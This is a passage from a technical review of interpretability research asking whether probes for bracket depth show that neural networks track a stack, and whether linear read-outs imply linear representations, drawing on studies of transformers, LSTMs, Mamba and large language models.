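If a probe reads the exact depth at every token and beats all of these baselines, the hidden states contain the number of open brackets, which is the size of the stack. But a stack also records the types of those brackets and the order in which they opened, which the depth alone does not show.

### A tally is enough for depth

Jiang notes that depth is the difference between two symbol counts, so it is easy to read from any hidden states that contain those counts. Rearranging the brackets doesn't change the counts, so a probe can recover depth even if the network doesn't record the brackets' order.

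In the languages Tiwari and colleagues used, counting is also enough for the network's own task. Singh describes Shuffle-k as k stacks with one bracket type each, and each of these stacks is equivalent to a counter. Success on Shuffle-k therefore cannot show that a network has a stack rather than a set of counters.

A single counter can check the form of some expressions that have a tree structure. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a transformer can recognise every language that a simple type of k-counter machine recognises, using two entries of each token's vector per counter. One of their examples is Boolean expressions with the operator written first, such as `and 1 or 0 1`, which means "1 and (0 or 1)". To check that an expression is complete, we can count how many expressions are still missing, starting at 1. An operator that takes two expressions supplies one missing expression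 but needs two more, so it adds 1, and each 0 or 1 subtracts 1. The count goes 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 and reaches zero exactly at the end.

A network can also have a stack that a depth probe misses. In their paper on recurrent networks, Bhattamishra and colleagues describe a known way to store a stack in one number, v. An empty stack is 0. Pushing a round bracket changes v to v/4 + 1/4, and pushing a square one changes it to v/4 + 3/4.

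| Open brackets | Depth | v |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 0.25 |
| `((` | 2 | 0.3125 |
| `[(` | 2 | 0.4375 |
| `[` | 1 | 0.75 |
| `([` | 2 | 0.8125 |
| `[[` | 2 | 0.9375 |

Every list of open brackets has its own value of v, and the top bracket is square whenever v is above one half. But two of the values for depth 2 lie between the two values for depth 1. A linear classifier given only v assigns each depth one unbroken range, so it can't classify all six values correctly. The proof by Bhattamishra and colleagues uses a version with a separate number for each stack symbol. The sum of those numbers rises with depth, so a linear classifier could read depth from it. Whether the probe succeeds therefore depends on how the network stores the stack.

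The networks that Sharma and colleagues trained on Dyck-(20,10) show a similar mismatch. When a closing bracket came at least 10 tokens after its opening bracket, the networks predicted its type correctly 98.2 to 100 percent of the time. With 20 types, this requires finding the right open bracket. Yet the linear probe for depth had an R² of only 0.44. Sharma and colleagues treat the depth and the top of the stack as separate variables, which seems right given how differently the two can behave.

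### What would count as evidence for a stack

A test for a stack needs labels for the types and order of the open brackets, and tokens at which the symbol counts alone don't determine those labels.

| Prefix | Open brackets | Depth | Legal closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| `([()[]` | `([` | 2 | `]` |
| `[(()[]` | `[(` | 2 | `)` |

Both prefixes contain two `(`, two `[`, one `)` and one `]`, and both end in the same four symbols. To tell them apart, a probe needs information about the order of the first two brackets.

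Without this matching, a tally predicts the type of the top bracket surprisingly well. Altabaa and colleagues choose the type of each pair independently at random, so a guess based on depth alone is right half the time in Dyck-2. Separate counts for round and square brackets are more useful, because if three of the four open brackets are round, the top one probably is too. The best guess from those counts has the following accuracy.

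| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from counts alone | 100% | 75% | 75% | 69% | 69% | 62% |

A probe for the top bracket that scores 70 percent on ordinary strings may therefore be reading nothing more than two counters.

Even a perfect probe score for the top bracket would be limited evidence of a stack. A network that perfectly predicts the legal next symbols in Dyck-2 must encode the top bracket's type in its last layer, along with whether the depth is zero. Probing for the brackets further down is more informative, because they don't affect the next prediction. A recurrent network must still retain them, but a transformer can look them up later, so it may solve the task perfectly with hidden states that never contain more than the top of the stack.

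A network might keep a record of the whole prefix instead of a counter or a stack. Counters and stacks both discard brackets that have been closed, so either would be in the same state after `[]()(` as after `(`. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tested for such a record by measuring how much of the variation in a transformer's hidden states remains among prefixes of the same length with the same number of open brackets. The number of open brackets explained at most 42 percent of the variance, and the full prefix explained about 97 percent at every layer. The paper concludes that the hidden states retain the prefix instead of a compact summary.

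The 97 percent is not surprising, because a hidden state depends on the tokens up to that point. The 42 percent is more informative, because it shows that these hidden states contain much more than a counter would. It doesn't show that the count is missing. A hidden state also contains its own token's symbol, for example, and a probe can read a quantity that accounts for only a small share of the variance. A powerful probe could work out the list of open brackets from a record of the prefix, so a probe that reads the list is better evidence for a stack if it is linear and has passed the controls for memorisation.

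### The contents of an LSTM's stack

After reading the depth from an LSTM trained on Dyck-2, Bhattamishra and colleagues tried to read the contents of the stack, using strings of 2 to 50 brackets with depths of up to 10. They added ten linear layers to the LSTM's output, one for each place in the stack. Each layer predicted whether its place contained a round bracket, a square bracket or nothing.

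However, they did not fit these layers to a finished network, as one would with a probe. They trained the LSTM and the ten layers together, with the combined loss

L = L_next + (1/20) · L_stack,

where L_next is the loss for predicting the legal next symbols and L_stack is the average loss of the ten layers. The second term rewards the LSTM for storing the contents of the stack in a form that a linear layer can read. Its small weight does not remove this effect, because training still lowers the total loss by improving the ten layers whenever this doesn't harm the main task.

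The LSTM and its extra layers could predict the stack elements on new strings, including strings of 52 to 150 brackets, which were longer than any in training. This shows that an LSTM can learn to store up to ten open brackets, in order, in a linearly readable form. It doesn't show whether an LSTM trained only to predict legal symbols would store them this way. Researchers could test this by freezing such an LSTM and then fitting the same ten layers. An LSTM that predicts every string correctly must distinguish the possible stacks somehow, but it might use a format that linear layers can't read.

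### Training on depth or on contents

Jiang compared three groups of four-layer networks that differed only in what they had learned to output. The first group learned to output the type of the top bracket in Dyck-2 strings. The second learned to output the exact depth, and the third a two-valued version of depth, so that it had as many possible answers as the first. Jiang then probed all three groups for the type of the top bracket.

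The test used only closing brackets that left the stack non-empty and exposed a bracket opened at least eight tokens earlier. At these tokens, a probe given the current symbol or the position did no better than about 50 percent, but one given the symbol counts reached 75 percent. Jiang therefore built a matched set like the pair of prefixes above, in which the counts and the last four symbols were the same for both answers. On this set, a probe that uses only the counts and the last four symbols gets exactly 50 percent.

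| Trained to output | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top bracket | Transformer | 53.0% | 72.8% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Top bracket | Mamba | 57.3% | 63.0% | 80.4% | 100% |
| Exact depth | Transformer | 49.8% | 54.5% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Exact depth | Mamba | 50.0% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| Two-valued depth | Transformer | 50.0% | 54.7% | 56.0% | 57.2% |
| Two-valued depth | Mamba | 53.5% | 52.9% | 54.8% | 52.5% |

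The 100 percent at layer 4 is expected, since the first group learned to output this label. Jiang therefore compares the groups at layer 3, where the probe identifies the top bracket in the first group's transformers but scores close to chance on the other two groups. A probe with a hidden layer did no better on the depth-trained networks, so the bracket's type was not stored in a nonlinear form that such a probe could recover.

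In Jiang's other experiments, probes decoded the depth of Dyck-2 strings from depth-trained transformers with 100 percent accuracy. Together, these results are a direct counterexample to inferring a stack from depth, because a probe can decode the depth perfectly even when the top bracket is almost unreadable. The network still holds each bracket's type at that bracket's own token, where attention could retrieve it, but computing depth doesn't require it.

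Jiang also trained networks to output the closing bracket that can legally come next, which is closer to the usual task. The top bracket was readable from these transformers with 98.9 percent accuracy at layer 2 and 100 percent in later layers. So we should expect a transformer trained on Dyck-2 in the usual way to represent the top of the stack. Jiang trained other networks to output the bracket just below the top, but since that was their training target, the results cannot show whether a network would represent it without such training.

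Jiang also tested whether networks keep distinctions that their task doesn't require. Jiang sorted four bracket types into two groups, trained networks to output only the group of the top bracket, and then probed for its exact type. The probes were 59.1 percent accurate on the transformer and 50.6 percent accurate on Mamba. A probe that could tell only the group would be right about half the time. By that comparison, the transformer kept a little extra information and Mamba almost none. Jiang instead compares the scores with a chance level of 25 percent and concludes that the networks preserve much of the finer distinction.

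#### The larger models

The difference between depth-trained and content-trained networks did not reappear in Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, which are much larger and had already been trained on text. In a first attempt, a probe could read the top bracket with 80.8 percent accuracy from one Mamba run but could barely read it from one Pythia run. The two runs had learned their task to different degrees, so the gap may not have come from the architectures. Jiang therefore probed each model when it first reached a fixed task accuracy and again at the end of training. Probe accuracy was 84.4 percent for Pythia and 84.9 percent for Mamba at the first point, and 85.6 and 87.1 percent at the end.

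Jiang concludes that the training target's effect is established only for the four-layer networks. The four scores are broken down by architecture, not by training target, so they show most directly that unequal training had caused the gap between Pythia and Mamba. One possible reason the training target mattered less is that the larger models could already represent bracket types. Before either model was trained on brackets, probes read the top bracket with 85.9 percent accuracy from Pythia and 84.4 percent from Mamba. However, these tests did not use the matched set, and symbol counts alone gave 75 percent accuracy on the small networks' strings, so part of the probes' accuracy may come from a tally.

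It is worth checking two networks' task accuracy before comparing them, because a network that has not finished learning can look like one that uses a different representation.

### Two algorithms for the same answer

Finding the top of the stack in a hidden state doesn't show how the network computed it. We can examine whether probes can help identify an algorithm by looking at a task for which researchers worked out the candidate algorithms in advance. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and to output the current order after each one. Most of their models started from Pythia-160M, which has twelve layers.

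One way to do this is to apply the rearrangements one at a time, with one step per layer. Another is to combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which works because

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄).

After l layers, this associative method has covered 2^l rearrangements, so it needs only seven layers for 100 of them, while the step-by-step method would need about 100. A third method first works out the parity (whether the rearrangements so far amount to an odd or even number of swaps), then finds the rest of the answer associatively. Each method would produce a different pattern of probe accuracy across layers, which Li and colleagues call its signature.

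| Method | Orders readable after layer l, out of T | When parity becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | l | with the order, or never |
| All at once | all, after a fixed number of layers | after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | 2^l | with the order, or never |
| Parity first | roughly doubles with each layer | after a fixed number of layers |

After four layers, for example, a probe should recover the order at 4 of 100 positions if the model works step by step, and at 16 if it works associatively.

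In all the trained models, the probe's accuracy rose roughly exponentially with layer number, which counts against the first two methods. A linear probe could recover parity from early layers in some models, but only from the last layer or not at all in the others. With three objects, probes at about the second layer of a parity-first model gave the correct order a probability of one third, as expected if they could recover only the parity, because three of the six possible orders share each parity.

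Li and colleagues also tested the models with activation patching. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, ran the model, and put back the original hidden states for the first part of the sequence at one layer, to see whether the original answer returned. The results sorted the models into the same two groups as the probes did. On sequences longer than those in training, parity-first models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong, while associative models started getting both wrong at the same length. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the data sometimes produced models in different groups.

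A probe for the final order at the last layer would have scored well on both groups without distinguishing them. Li and colleagues could tell them apart because they probed every layer, added a second variable on which the methods disagreed, and checked the result by intervening. They describe the signatures as necessary but not sufficient. We can reject a method if the model lacks its signature, but we can't confirm it from a match alone, since other methods could produce the same signature.

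Jiang could read bracket depth almost perfectly after one transformer layer, which rules out algorithms that need several layers to compute depth in those networks. Several one-layer algorithms remain possible. Probing for quantities that only some of them compute, such as separate counts of opening and closing brackets, would help tell them apart.

The methods that Li and colleagues found may not carry over to brackets, which are an easier problem. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state-tracking problems into four levels of difficulty. Tracking five objects is in the hardest level, while bracket languages with limited depth are in the second easiest. The paper finds that frontier Gemini, Claude and GPT models do well on the two easier levels, but their performance on the two harder ones falls as sequences grow, dropping to almost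 zero on the hardest problems.

### Many attention patterns for one language

Wen and colleagues asked how much two transformers can differ internally if both solve the same bracket language. They studied two-layer networks on Dyck-(k,m) and assumed that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. They proved that a certain condition on the second layer's attention is necessary for perfect predictions on strings of any length, and sufficient if the rest of the network is suitable.

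Every matched pair must cancel out in the attention output. Inserting thousands of `()` pairs into a string does not change which closing bracket is legal next. If each pair left a small remainder, the remainders would add up until they outweighed the signal from the unclosed brackets, and the network would make mistakes. For the pairs to cancel, the attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner must differ by a fixed amount, whichever closing bracket is the current token. The value vectors can then compensate for that difference.

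This leaves the attention pattern largely free. It may concentrate on the top of the stack, but it may also be completely uniform. To see how uniform attention can work, let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be separate directions for round brackets at depths 1 to 3, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be directions for square ones. An opening bracket contributes its own direction, and the matching closing bracket contributes the same direction with a minus sign. For the two prefixes compared earlier, the sums are

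`([()[]`: r₁ + s₂ + r₃ − r₃ + s₃ − s₃ = r₁ + s₂

`[(()[]`: s₁ + r₂ + r₃ − r₃ + s₃ − s₃ = s₁ + r₂.

Uniform attention divides each sum by the length of the string, and layer normalisation removes that factor. The result contains every open bracket with its type and depth, which is everything a stack contains. A linear probe on the attention output could therefore read the whole stack, even though the attention weights show no trace of one. The feed-forward block then only has to extract the top bracket, so a probe placed after the block might not find the rest.

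Trained networks also varied widely. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks on Dyck-(2,4) from 40 random starting points, and the networks predicted at least 97 percent of the tested closing brackets correctly. On one 16-bracket prefix, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. Most networks did not show the clear focus on the top of the stack that Ebrahimi and colleagues had reported. When the researchers fixed the first layer to give each combination of bracket type and depth its own entry, the difference fell to 0.24. Much of the variation therefore depends on how constrained the first layer is.

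Attention patterns can also suggest a structure that the network doesn't need. Wen and colleagues trained some networks only to copy bracket strings and found heads that attended mainly to closing brackets, although copying a bracket requires no information about the others. They also proved that two transformers that compute different functions can share any chosen weight matrix, if they are large enough. So neither an attention map nor a single weight matrix is enough to identify what a network computes.

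A probe at one layer also examines only one part of the network, though these proofs are not about probes. It can show that the top bracket, or the whole list, is readable at that layer, but many different calculations could have put it there. Li and colleagues' study is consistent with this because it drew its conclusions from all the layers together and from interventions.

Wen and colleagues' theorem also has a testable consequence that doesn't depend on the attention pattern. In the networks it covers, adding matched pairs to the start of a string must not change the later predictions. When Wen and colleagues penalized such changes during training, the networks did better on strings about 16 times as long as those they had learned from. Researchers could make the same comparison on hidden states. If the hidden states change a great deal when a matched pair is added, they contain more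 than a counter or a stack would.

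## Whether a linear read-out means a linear representation

A linear probe can read depth from hidden states that do not lie along a line. So even if a probe reads the exact depth and passes every control, the model may not have a "depth direction" along which each open bracket moves the hidden state one step further. The general idea that models store properties along directions is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Many methods rely on it, including attempts to steer a model by adding a direction to its hidden states.

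### Three codes for four depths

A network could store depths 0 to 3 in any of the following ways.

| Depth | Line | Separate entries | Arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| 2 | 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| 3 | 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The line code stores the depth as the size of one entry. The separate-entry code has one entry for each depth. The arc code places the four depths 60 degrees apart on a half circle.

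A linear classifier can read the depth perfectly from all three. On the line, it can use the earlier rule that picks the depth nearest to a value. With separate entries, the score for each depth is that depth's entry. On the arc, the weights for each depth can be the coordinates of that depth's point. A token at depth 1 then gets scores of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 for depths 0 to 3, so the classifier picks depth 1.

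Regression also recovers depth perfectly from the first two codes, with weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the separate entries. On the arc, the best fit is 1.5 − 1.4x, where x is the first coordinate, and it predicts depths of 0.1, 0.8, 2.2 and 2.9. The R² is 0.98, and rounding gives the right depth every time. If the data were slightly noisy, few researchers would suspect a curve from that score.

The difference matters for editing the depth. On the line, adding the same vector always raises the depth by one. With the other two codes, the step from depth 0 to 1 points in a different direction from the step from 2 to 3.

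The code a network uses also affects how well a probe predicts depths outside its training data. If we fit ridge regression with a very small penalty to depths 0 and 1 only, it fits both depths almost perfectly in all three codes. At depth 3, however, it predicts 3 on the line, 0.5 with separate entries and 1 on the arc. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a language model's representation of the mean of a normal distribution, where probes trained at one point on the curve work nearby and get worse with distance. Sharma and colleagues' depth probe, which was about four levels off on strings deeper than those it was fitted on, might have failed for the same reason, though their network might also have computed large depths less accurately.

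Some networks do seem to represent depth roughly linearly. *Fisher-Rao Geodesic Attention* (2026) describes a modified attention mechanism that gives every query and key a learned scale. After training on Dyck-2, each level of nesting multiplied the query's scale in the second layer by about 0.69 and the key's by about 1.18, so the logarithm of the key-to-query ratio rises by about 0.54 per level. Nothing in the training specified that the scale should encode depth. However, ordinary transformers have no such scale, so this is not evidence about how they store depth.

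### Storing along a direction and reading along one

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Under linear representation, the hidden state is a sum

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where each z is the value of a property and each a is a fixed vector for that property. Under linear accessibility, every property has a probe vector b for which b·h is close to z. The first claim is about how the network builds the hidden state, and the second is about what a linear probe can get out of it.

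The vectors a and b can differ even when both claims hold. Suppose a network stores depth along (1, 0) and another property along (0.6, 0.8). To keep the other property from affecting a depth probe's output, the probe's weights must be at right angles to (0.6, 0.8). The weights (1, −0.75) meet this condition and recover the depth exactly, but they point 37 degrees away from the direction in which the network stores depth.

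A network can also store properties linearly without making them linearly accessible. This can happen when the hidden state holds more properties than it has entries, with only a few active at a time. If at most k of m properties are active, a nonlinear decoder can recover them from a number of entries proportional to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that for a linear probe, the factor k in this expression rises to nearly k². So a linear probe can fail even when the representation is linear, and it can succeed when depth has no single direction, as on the arc.

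### Why random features can be enough

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that a linear probe will succeed on almost any sufficiently rich set of features. They start from a known result about random functions. Suppose each entry of a hidden state is an untrained, random function of the input. We can write any of a wide class of smooth properties as a weighted average over all the random functions that might have been drawn. A hidden state with d entries contains only a sample of these functions, but a linear probe can compute a weighted average over that sample, which is close to the full average when d is large.

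The error shrinks as the sample grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, some linear probe has a mean squared error of at most ε if

d ≥ kK²R²/(εδ),

where k is the number of properties, K limits the size of each random function, and R measures how complicated the properties are. For one property with K and R both equal to 1, an error of 0.01 with 95 percent probability needs at most 1/(0.01 × 0.05) = 2,000 entries.

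This result applies to wide networks, but it doesn't establish how wide they must be. A property that changes sharply with small changes in the input has a large R and may need far more entries than a real network has. The formula therefore doesn't show that a probe would succeed on an untrained bracket network with 64 entries per token, so bracket studies need to measure an untrained baseline.

Kutluozen and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation. They drew two numbers between −1 and 1, passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed only the results to a small neural network. They trained some copies of the network to output the two numbers through a linear layer and left others with their random weights. At a width of about 100, a linear probe already recovered both numbers from the untrained network almost perfectly, so the probe's accuracy could no longer distinguish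 trained networks from untrained ones.

### Three tests beyond accuracy

To distinguish the networks, Kutluozen and colleagues define a "linear world model" as a network whose hidden states are mostly a linear function of the chosen properties. They propose three tests for whether a network qualifies.

#### Predicting the hidden states from the property

Reverse predictivity turns an ordinary probe around. It fits the best linear prediction of the hidden state h from the property z and reports the share of the variation that this prediction explains:

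R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − Wz − μ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖².

Here E is the average over inputs, and W and μ are the fitted weights and constants. If the hidden states encoded only depth, and all four depths were equally common, the line code would score 1, the arc 0.75 and the separate entries 0.33.

R²_rev for depth cannot exceed the share of the hidden states' variance that lies along their leading direction, because a single number can explain variation along only one direction. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report the score as a fraction of this ceiling. For r independent properties, the ceiling is the share of variance along the r leading directions.

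#### Looking at the leading directions

Spectral concentration measures whether the properties account for the directions along which the hidden states vary most. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds those directions in order of variance. The test takes the first r, rescales each to the same variance, and averages the share of variance in each that a linear function of the properties explains. A score near 1 means that the properties linearly explain almost all the variance along these directions.

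#### Changing the conditions

The last test trains a probe under one condition and applies it under another. In the simulation, the training points lay within 0.8 of the centre and the test points further out. With brackets, a researcher could train the probe on shallow strings and test it on deep ones.

In the simulated networks with 1,024 entries, storing the two numbers along directions with little variance increased the weight penalty.

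| Network | Ordinary R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | R² outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight penalty | 1.00 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained, no weight penalty | 1.00 | 0.786 | close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

An ordinary probe scores perfectly on all three networks, but reverse predictivity separates them clearly. The other two tests separate the networks less well at this width, because a wide random network also scores fairly high on them.

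#### What a low score means

Having a linear world model is a stricter condition than having a direction that encodes depth. Suppose that one entry of a 64-number hidden state equals the depth exactly, and the other 63 vary just as much for unrelated reasons. Depth then explains 1/64 of the variance in the hidden state, so reverse predictivity is below 2 percent, even though the network stores depth along a single direction. A network that tracks six bracket types, their positions and the current symbol should have low reverse predictivity for any one depth.

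Kutluozen and colleagues also say that a property "encoded faithfully along a curved manifold" (a smooth curve or surface) gets a low score, because their measures are linear. The half circle still gets 0.75, but a curve that winds around several times could score close to zero. So we can't tell from a low score alone whether depth lies on a curve or shares the hidden state with a lot of other information.

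To help with this, we could predict the hidden states once from depth as a number and once from the average hidden state at each depth, then divide the first R² by the second. The ratio is 1 for the line code, 0.75 for the arc and 0.33 for separate entries, and entries unrelated to depth don't change it. Position and the current symbol are related to depth, so we would need to control for them.

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) predicts hidden states from several groups of properties at once, then removes one group and measures how much worse the prediction gets. The models tested included BERT, and the syntax group included a word's depth in its sentence's grammatical tree. Syntax and word identity each explained some variation in the hidden states that the other did not. For brackets, the same method would show whether stack depth adds anything to a prediction from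 position and symbol.

### Results from image models

The real networks that Kutluozen and colleagues tested were vision models. Their main test set was computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals, in two visual styles. Each figure had a horizontal position and a depth, which gave 12 numbers to predict. The table compares DINOv3-B/16, a transformer trained on unlabelled images, with an untrained copy.

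| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation when the probe moves to the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Training changes the new measures much more than it changes ordinary R². Even so, the trained model is far from a linear world model, because the positions explain less than a fifth of the variation in its hidden states. In the same family of models, larger ones gave more accurate probes but lower reverse predictivity.

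The comparison came out differently on simpler images of a single shape against a plain background, where reverse R² was 0.61 for untrained copies of DINOv3-B/16 and 0.09 for the trained model. When position and size account for most of what changes in an image, a network that passes the image on with little processing will score highly. On another simple image set, the raw pixels scored 0.84. Bracket strings are simple inputs too, so a high reverse score on them would need the same comparison with an untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues write that their tests would apply unchanged to language models, but they did not run them on any.

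### A count that follows a curve

The clearest example of a curved code in a large language model also involves counting. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens of different lengths without their character counts. To determine whether the next word fits, it has to track the number of characters since the last line break and compare that with the usual line width.

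A linear regression on the hidden states after an early layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, which by the usual standard would be strong evidence for a count direction. But when the researchers averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages, they needed six directions to capture 95 percent of the variance. Within that six-dimensional space, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles.

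Along the curve, vectors for neighbouring counts point in similar directions, vectors for counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and vectors for counts further apart still are similar again. Vectors on a straight line through the origin could not alternate in this way.

Gurnee and colleagues then intervened. Deleting the six-dimensional space had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. They also took a line that was 42 characters long and replaced the model's count with another count c:

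new state = old state − (average state at 42) + (average state at c).

Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. The curve is therefore part of how the model does the task, not an artifact of the researchers' analysis.

#### Why a model might prefer a curve

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for a model to place counts along a curve. First, a curve can keep large counts distinguishable. If neighbouring counts on a line are far enough apart to be told apart despite noise, the vector for 150 has to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers rescale their hidden states, which pushes the large counts close together. For example, if we store a count c as (c, 1) and rescale it to length 1, counts 1 and 2 are 18 degrees apart, but counts 149 and 150 are only 0.003 degrees apart. A curve that twists through several dimensions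 can keep all its points at similar distances from the origin and still separate neighbours. Second, a curve takes far fewer dimensions than giving each of the 150 counts its own.

The other reason is that attention compares tokens with dot products. If the model stored the count i and the line width w as plain numbers, their product would keep growing with i and would not peak as i approaches w. If they are instead stored as points on a unit circle, at angles θᵢ and θ_w, their dot product is cos(θᵢ − θ_w), which is largest when the angles match. Rotating one of the points first moves the peak to a few characters before the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this, with different heads responding at different distances from the line's end.

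The resolution argument is weaker for bracket depth, which rarely goes above 10 in these experiments. In the same model, the number of characters remaining covers a smaller range than the character count, and only two dimensions captured 92 percent of its variance. The comparison argument still applies to depth, since Yao and colleagues' hand-built network finds the top of the stack by comparing depths stored as angles.

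#### Finding a curve does not mean that the model uses it

Other studies suggest that the answer depends on the model and the task. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) looks for the same character-count curve in Llama-3.1-8B and treats a helix as a reasonable target shape when training the model to break lines better. But *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that Qwen compares two numbers using a linear representation, although its hidden states also contain a curved one. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) kept only the part of the hidden states that it associates with linear codes. This made OLMo and LLaMA worse at some arithmetic problems, while Qwen improved on every test. A plot of the average hidden states can therefore show that a curve exists, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

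### Bracket depth in Gemma and Qwen

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, applied the same kind of analysis to bracket depth in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. Their samples covered depths from 0 to 10, half from real code and half from generated strings. In the middle and later layers, a single direction captured more than 90 percent of the variance among the average hidden states for each depth. They conclude that depth lies on a one-dimensional curve that is already present at the input layer.

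However, their own measurements suggest a simpler explanation. In the Gemma-2-2B layer they plotted, the average for depth 0 pointed in a different direction from the averages for depths 2 to 10, which were almost identical. If the averages for all depths above zero were the same point, one direction would capture 100 percent of the variance among them and the depth 0 average, but it would show only whether any bracket was open.

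Depth 0 can differ from the other depths even if the model does no counting. An opening bracket always has a depth of at least 1, so in a string of brackets every token at depth 0 is a closing bracket, while most other depths have both kinds. The average input vector for depth 0 will then differ from the others because it is an average over closing brackets only. Bassi and Tomar attribute the early structure to token identity, which fits this account, although the symbol alone doesn't determine the depth.

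The probes did not read the exact depth well either. They were right for at least 99 percent of the training tokens but only 53 to 57 percent of the test tokens. Bassi and Tomar compare this with a chance level of 9 percent for 11 depths, which is too low if some depths are more common than others. They also found individual components of the Gemma models' hidden states that rise steadily with depth or respond most at the greatest depth, so these models probably carry some information about depth beyond whether it is zero. The results do not show that the models place the depths in order along a line or a curve.

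### Tree depth in reasoning models

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for linear codes of tree depth in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Tree depth is closely related to stack depth because nested brackets correspond to a tree, in which each pair is a branch of the pair around it.

The researchers gave the models a drawing of a small binary tree, with one or two levels below the root and randomly shuffled numbers as labels. The models had to list the nodes on the shortest path between two nodes, or along a route through three. The researchers collected the hidden states for the nodes in the final answer and reduced them to their 10 leading directions. They trained the probes on half of the 1,000 examples and tested them on the rest. One probe used ridge regression to predict each node's depth. They fitted another to find a space of two to five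 dimensions in which the straight-line distance between two nodes matched the number of steps between them in the tree.

The table gives the depth probe's highest correlation with the true depth across all layers. The reasoning models are versions of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Paths exactly right | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5B | 23% | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, 7B | 71% | 0.42 |
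| Reasoning, 14B | 89% | 0.37 |
| Chat, 1.8B | 3% | 0.21 |
| Chat, 7B | 7% | 0.30 |
| Chat, 14B | 18% | 0.34 |

The correlations were higher than when the nodes were shuffled, and probes trained on separate parts of the data found similar directions. But a correlation of 0.42 means the linear prediction accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation in depth. The 14B reasoning model solved the most problems but had the lowest depth correlation of the three reasoning models. A probe trained on the smaller trees reached only 0.2 to 0.3 on trees with three or four levels below the root. Dawes and colleagues suggest that distances between nodes may transfer to new trees more easily than absolute depth, which needs a fixed reference to the root.

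Some of the depth signal could also come from a node's place in the answer. In a tree with two levels below the root, a direct path of five nodes always has depths 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. The baseline with shuffled nodes does not control for this shortcut.

The models may represent depth well despite the low correlations. Keeping 50 directions instead of 10 gave noticeably better probes, so reducing them to 10 had removed useful information. A regression can also miss depths that a classifier would separate easily. The main experiment has only three depths, so a simple check would be to train a three-way classifier on the same hidden states. If it did much better than the regression, the models would be distinguishing the depths without placing them evenly along a line.

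The distance probe did better, although no arrangement of points could have made it perfect. A node halfway down the tree has a parent and two children, each one step from it and two steps from one another. In ordinary space, two points can match these distances only if they are on exactly opposite sides of the node, and three points can't all be opposite one another. The problem disappears if squared distances represent the steps, because each branch can then have its own direction at right angles to the others.

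Dawes and colleagues also tried their probes on less artificial problems. On school mathematics questions, where another language model labelled which reasoning steps depended on which, the depth correlation was 0.49 in the 14B reasoning model and 0.52 in the 14B chat model. The correlation was highest, at 0.91, in the reasoning model on two kinds of tree question from the HiBench benchmark, although that model answered only 21 percent of the held-out questions correctly.

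In the original tree task, deleting the depth direction together with the distance space sharply reduced the number of correct paths, but that test does not separate the effect of depth from the effect of distance. On the mathematics questions, the researchers deleted the depth direction alone. Among questions the reasoning model had originally answered correctly, accuracy fell by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a random deletion. In the chat model it fell by 18.4 points, compared with 6.2.

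## Whether the model uses the depth that the probe reads

A depth probe would score the same whether or not the rest of the network uses depth. Belinkov points out that once the researcher has collected the hidden states, the experiment no longer involves the network's own task.

Early attempts to test this by changing the hidden states gave mixed results. Belinkov describes a 2018 study in which Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's hidden states to improve a probe's predictions of whether a subject was singular or plural. The model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement, which suggests that it used what the probe read. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues instead removed properties such as parts of speech, and found that removing an easily readable property did not always harm the model's performance much.

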